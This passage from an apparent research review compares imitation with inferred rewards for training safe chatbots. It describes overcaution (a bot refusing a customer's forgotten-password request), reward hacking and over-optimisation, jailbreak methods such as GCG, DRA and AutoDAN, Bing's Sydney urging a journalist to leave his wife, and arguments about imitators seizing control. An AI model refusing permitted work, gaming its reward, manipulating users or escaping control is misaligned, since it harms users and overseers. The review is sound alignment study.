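| Policies exploit faults in inferred rewards | Direct, but without a comparison to preference-trained rewards |
| Imitation keeps a model closer to known behaviour | Indirect, and partly against the claim |
| Inference turns a demonstrator's mistakes into goals | A mathematical argument, but no experiment |

### Inspecting the reward

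Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changes a model without producing a separate record of what it learned to value. Inverse reinforcement learning produces a reward, so developers can check how it scores dangerous replies before they train the model, and fix it if the scores are high. However, a large reward network is about as hard to interpret as the policy. Many different rewards also explain the same behaviour, so a reward that scores the tested replies correctly may still be wrong about others.

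PARED deals with the first problem by using only eight named features. Wiliński and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prevent over-optimisation, but it let them identify a shortcut based on length. However, such a reward can't detect faults that its features don't cover. IR³ can find suspicious features in a larger network, but it needs known examples of reward hacking.

### A refusal that generalises well and one that doesn't

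Suppose all the company's relevant demonstrations concern requests to get into a colleague's account without the password. Staff refuse 95% of them, and the starting model refuses 50%. At least two simple rewards explain this equally well: a broad one that favours refusing any request to get into an account without its password, and a narrow one that favours refusing only if the account belongs to someone else. With $\beta=1$, either reward fits the demonstrations with a weight of $\log19$, or about 2.94, which multiplies the odds of refusal by 19.

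| Request | Refused before training | Broad reward | Broad reward, $\beta=0.5$ | Narrow reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A colleague's account | 50% | 95% | 99.7% | 95% |
| An ex-partner's account, to find out where she is | 40% | 93% | 99.6% | 93% |
| The customer's own account, after forgetting the password | 2% | 28% | 88% | 2% |

The broad reward generalises well to the ex-partner's account, which no demonstration mentions, but badly to the forgotten password. Halving $\beta$ raises the bot's refusal rate by 7 percentage points on dangerous requests and by 60 points on harmless ones. A few demonstrations of staff helping locked-out customers would rule out the broad reward, but more refusals of the same kind would not.

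SFT has the same problem, because the refusals don't show the model when to stop refusing either. The company could find the fault by using the inferred reward to score a refusal and a helpful answer to each of its common questions, or by asking an SFT model those questions. The inferred reward's only advantage here is that the company can run the check before training the policy.

Existing results don't settle whether inferred rewards or imitation generalises better. R-AIRL's critics helped rank answers in subjects they hadn't trained on, but the reward that Zeng and colleagues inferred from mostly helpful dialogues ranked safety examples no better than chance.

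### Rewards for seven kinds of harm

Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Reward Scaling for LLM Alignment*, applied reward inference directly to refusals. They published the work at the ICLR conference in 2026. Their method, DR-IRL, has three stages:

1. Collect 1,000 harmful instructions in each of seven categories: insults, discrimination, crime, physical harm, mental health, privacy and property, and ethics. The model being trained writes a demonstration for each, consisting of reasoning steps of at most five words and then a refusal.
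2. Fit a separate reward model for each category, using the two-level method from *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*. The refusals are the positives and the starting model's own replies are the negatives.
3. Train the policy with GRPO on these rewards, giving some prompts more weight than others.

The weight multiplies the usual GRPO advantage, and is

$$\alpha=\frac{\sigma(\delta)}{\sigma(\bar\delta)}\cdot\frac{\sigma(\bar R_{\text{filtered}})}{\sigma(\bar R)}.$$

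Here $\delta$ measures how different the model's reply is from the demonstration. It is one minus the average similarity between each sentence of the demonstration and the closest sentence of the reply. $\bar\delta$ is the average of $\delta$ over the category, and $\bar R$ is the category's average reward gap between demonstrations and replies. The filtered version of $\bar R$ leaves out extreme gaps.

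If $\bar\delta$ is 0.3, the first factor is 1.12 for a prompt with $\delta=0.6$ and 0.91 for one with $\delta=0.1$. The formula therefore gives slightly more weight to prompts where the model's reply differs most from the refusal. In one passage, Cheng and colleagues describe a high weight as a sign of an easy prompt, but elsewhere they say the scaling concentrates training on the hardest cases.

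The tests of DR-IRL used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2-7B. StrongReject scores a model's replies to harmful requests disguised by two jailbreak methods, and 1 is the safest score. The WildChat column gives the share of highly toxic prompts that the model refused, and GSM8K tests whether it can still do school mathematics. STAIR is a rival safety method that rewards reasoning steps.

| | StrongReject, Llama | StrongReject, Qwen | WildChat, Llama | WildChat, Qwen | GSM8K, Llama | GSM8K, Qwen |
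|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.41 | 0.38 | 47.9% | 47.5% | 85.6% | 87.5% |
| SFT | 0.47 | 0.50 | 50.7% | 58.5% | 72.0% | 82.3% |
| GRPO | 0.81 | 0.52 | 55.6% | 56.1% | 82.4% | 82.9% |
| STAIR | 0.88 | 0.85 | 69.9% | 80.6% | 87.6% | 85.8% |
| Inferred rewards without scaling | 0.89 | 0.60 | 67.5% | 72.0% | 87.1% | 87.1% |
| DR-IRL | 0.94 | 0.88 | 74.2% | 81.5% | 88.1% | 89.7% |

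Across eight benchmarks and two models, DR-IRL was best or tied for best on 15 of 16 scores. The baselines included DPO, a stepwise version of DPO, and a model that generates its own preference data.

The comparison with SFT doesn't show that inference is safer than imitation, because the SFT models in this table were trained on a different dataset, which combined three public collections covering helpfulness, safety and jailbreaks. The table has no SFT model trained on the same 7,000 refusals. In a further test with 3-billion-parameter models, Cheng and colleagues say that SFT, DPO and GRPO used identical data, and that DR-IRL scored 4 to 5 points above GRPO, the next best, on StrongReject. It's unclear what "identical" covers, since DPO needs pairs of responses and the refusal set has one response per prompt.

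The GRPO row is a closer baseline for the inferred rewards, which add about eight points on StrongReject with both models. But the data changed along with the reward, so some of that gain may come from the 7,000 added safety examples. PARED, by contrast, has an SFT baseline trained on the same demonstrations. In one printed conversation, a child asks how to use a pipe as a weapon and then how to use an animal. The original model suggested weapons. The SFT and PARED models both refused, and the PARED model suggested more things the child could do instead.

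Some of DR-IRL's figures need checking:

- Scaling raised the StrongReject score by 4 points on Llama but by 28 on Qwen. Adding the same weights to DPO and PPO gave 7 to 8 points. Since the weights usually differ from one by a small fraction, the Qwen result is surprisingly large.
- On five of the eight benchmarks, the GRPO scores for Llama and Qwen differ by exactly 0.50 points. Separate evaluations of two models would very rarely produce this pattern.

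The seven reward models together ranked the written refusal above the model's own reply in 91.1% of pairs, about 10 points better than a public reward model from OpenAI. This tests whether they recognise the demonstrations, which have an unusual format that the reward models could have learned instead of safety. The test used 1,000 prompts per category, the same number as the training set, and may have reused the training prompts. Using separate reward models made little difference, since a single one achieved 0.918 on StrongReject, compared with 0.936 for the seven, and took about a sixth less compute.

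### Attacks and harmless requests

Cheng and colleagues also attacked their Llama model in three ways. Against GCG, which adds a misleading string of characters to the request, DR-IRL refused 97.0% of the time and STAIR 91.3%. Against DRA, which disguises the request and has the model reconstruct it, the rates were 64.9% and 42.0%. Against AutoDAN, which writes natural-sounding jailbreak prompts, DR-IRL refused 59.0% of the time, hardly more than the starting model's 55.8%. Cheng and colleagues didn't attack an SFT model or one trained without scaling, so we can't attribute the extra resistance to the inferred rewards.

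A bot that refuses everything would do well on all these tests. One of the eight benchmarks, XSTest, is meant to detect exaggerated caution, but Cheng and colleagues report only refusal rates on it and count a higher rate as better. The steady GSM8K scores offer little reassurance, because school mathematics doesn't resemble a dangerous request the way a question about a forgotten password does. Every demonstration in the dataset is a refusal, as in the worked example. The company should therefore measure how often its bot refuses ordinary questions that contain words like "bypass" or "break into".

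### Optimising a proxy

A learned reward is a proxy for what the company wants, and hard optimisation exploits the differences between the two. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) found that optimising a reward model at first improved summaries and later made them worse. To study this without paying for human labels, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used a "gold" reward model in place of people. Researchers trained a proxy reward model on the gold model's labels, optimised a policy against the proxy, and tracked the gold score as the policy moved away from its starting point. Larger policies gained less from this training than smaller ones and over-optimised by about the same amount. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) notes that larger proxy models and more data reduce the problem but aren't always feasible.

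These studies used preference labels. To adapt the test to demonstrations, researchers could have the gold model pick the best of many replies to each prompt, infer a reward from those replies, and track the gold score during training. A limited search up to October 2026 found no such study. There is incidental evidence, though. When Ye and colleagues froze their critic, the student's replies grew much longer, and some of R-AIRL's rewards rose while accuracy didn't.

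Rewards trained on demonstrations may be easier to exploit than rewards trained on preferences. They are more likely to score a response by who wrote it instead of how good it is. The two responses in a preference pair often come from the same model, so authorship can't explain why one was preferred. Retraining the reward model as the policy changes can help, but DR-IRL finishes training its reward models before it trains the policy.

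Demonstrations can also limit how far a policy optimises a reward from another source. *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trains the policy to match the reward that demonstrations receive instead of maximising the reward. For example, if replies written by staff average 7 out of 10 on a politeness score, a bot is trained to average 7 as well, not 10. This method performed about as well as tuned baselines on two language tasks.

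A good argument for SFT is that it gives the model no reward score to exploit. But KL-regularised RL also limits how far a policy can move from the reference model. If rewards lie between 0 and $R$, the optimal policy can multiply a reply's probability by at most $e^{R/\beta}$. With $R/\beta=1$, a harmful reply with a probability of one in a million stays below three in a million. With $R/\beta=10$, it could reach 2.2%, so the limit is useful only when the KL penalty is strong relative to the range of rewards.

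SFT has no comparable limit on how much it changes the model's behaviour on prompts unlike the demonstrations. Chen, Razin and colleagues found that SFT damaged other abilities more than RL with a verifier did, and their measurements included two safety tests. Training the bot to imitate the staff on familiar questions may therefore change how it behaves elsewhere.

### Recovering from its own errors

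On-policy training might let a bot practise recovering from its own errors. For safety, this would be useful when a bot has been tricked into starting a harmful answer and needs to stop. The staff never start such answers, so SFT has no examples of stopping. The inferred reward has the same problem, because it has to score half-finished harmful answers and the demonstrations contain nothing like them.

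RARO's backtracking on number puzzles and InversePRM's results on household tasks are evidence that practice can improve accuracy. Neither study tested whether a model learns to abandon a harmful answer.

### Human goals in an imitator

Stuart Russell, who posed the IRL problem with Ng, has a more fundamental objection to imitation. He told a US Senate subcommittee that people choose their words to achieve goals, such as selling a product or winning office (Russell, 2023, *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*). In his view, a model that learns to imitate those words may also learn to pursue goals, and a conversation can trigger this behavior. His example was Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which wrote page after page urging the journalist Kevin Roose to leave his wife for it. The episode fits his account, but a model could also produce such text by continuing a romantic scene without pursuing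 any goal. Russell says we have no way to find out what a model's objectives are.

The talk *How Not To Destroy the World With AI* (2023) argues that the danger of a machine learning goals by imitating people depends on the kind of goal. If the machine learns to want climate change mitigated, everyone benefits, no matter who does it. If it learns to want coffee or power for itself, it competes with people. IRL as the talk describes it avoids this competition, because a robot that sees that a person likes coffee makes that person a cup instead of wanting one for itself.

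Cohen and Hutter give the best reply in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. A model that took control and allowed extinction would therefore be imitating people very badly, which an advanced imitator should not do. Cohen and Hutter also think a goal-directed process inside the imitator is unlikely to seize control to improve its predictions, because it would never have seen its actions affect anything outside the computation and so would have no reason to model such effects.

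Their argument concerns extinction, so it doesn't rule out lesser harms that people commit, such as fraud and manipulation. It also assumes that the imitation remains good as the model becomes more capable. A system with a person's ambitions but far greater abilities wouldn't closely resemble anybody, and Russell's warning is mainly about such systems.

Even if Russell is right about imitation, current IRL for language models doesn't provide the alternative he describes. The support company's reward measures how closely the bot's text resembles the staff's. If staff end difficult chats early to meet a quota, the reward favours ending chats early, and the bot learns the habit just as an imitator would. The method has no step for working out what the staff want and then helping them get it. SFT and IRL also start from the same pretrained model, which may already have learned human goals from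 its training text. The KL penalty then keeps the policy close to that model.

Russell proposes a machine that remains uncertain about the true objective and learns about it from people as it works. Such a machine would have reason to defer to them and let them switch it off. *The Alignment Auditor* infers a distribution over rewards but trains the policy only on that distribution's average.

### Mistakes treated as goals

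In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Christiano questions whether inference can find out what people want. He imagines having unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and argues that nobody knows how to get from the table to even a rough account of what the person wants. A perfect model of the person's behaviour only reproduces it. To do better than the person, the machine also needs a model of the person's mistakes, which it can use to identify the behaviour to discard. Predicting behaviour more accurately doesn't provide that model, because a prediction can be just as accurate when the behaviour is a mistake.

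He notes that many IRL methods assume people choose at random with a bias towards better actions. Maximum-entropy IRL makes this assumption, and most of the language-model methods inherit it. The assumption allows for occasional slips but not for systematic errors. If staff recommend reinstalling in 90% of cases where restarting would be enough, and the starting model recommends each half the time, the inferred reward is higher for reinstalling than for restarting by $\log9$, or 2.2.

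Christiano accepts that simple error models have been good enough in narrow domains, and a support desk may be one. Russell thinks the more general worry about irrational agents has little practical importance. According to *Large language models can provide “normative assumptions” for learning human preferences*, he pointed to a 1997 game that Kasparov won against the computer Deep Blue, and said it would be ridiculous to infer that Kasparov had been trying to lose. According to the essay, he is right, but this judgement relies on assumptions that can't come from Kasparov's moves alone. As the title suggests, a language model could supply them by using what it has learned about people to guess which actions were mistakes. The company could have a model flag doubtful staff replies before inferring a reward, though the model may share the staff's misconceptions.

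### Bad demonstrations

*Inverse-RLignment* claims that demonstrations are always of higher quality and less noisy than preference data. The refusals that Cheng and colleagues print are a counterexample, even though they checked some refusals by hand. Given the statement that rural children aren't as smart as city children, the model cited a language barrier as one reason for refusing. It also refused to discuss the statement that men often face unfair treatment too. Such errors are predictable because the prompt asked the model why it had refused each instruction, which ruled out any response except a refusal.

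If SFT or IRL matches the demonstrations exactly, it copies their errors at the same rate as they occur there. The two methods differ when the company optimises the reward further. In the table, an error is represented by a single feature of the reward, whose weight is fitted at $\beta=1$ before the model is trained at $\beta=0.5$.

| | Starting model | Staff | Policy, $\beta=1$ | Policy, $\beta=0.5$ |
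|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error more common among staff | 5% | 20% | 20% | 54% |
| Error less common among staff | 30% | 10% | 10% | 2.8% |

Stronger optimisation therefore removes errors that the staff make less often than the starting model and makes more frequent those they make more often. A company that only counts errors in its demonstrations would miss this, since error rates of 10% and 20% look similar but have opposite effects when the starting model's rate is between them.

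A limited search up to October 2026 found no experiment comparing SFT with an inferred reward when some demonstrations contain planted errors. The company could run one by adding a known wrong fix to 5%, 10% and 20% of its staff's replies, training bots both ways at several values of $\beta$, and counting how often each bot recommends that fix.
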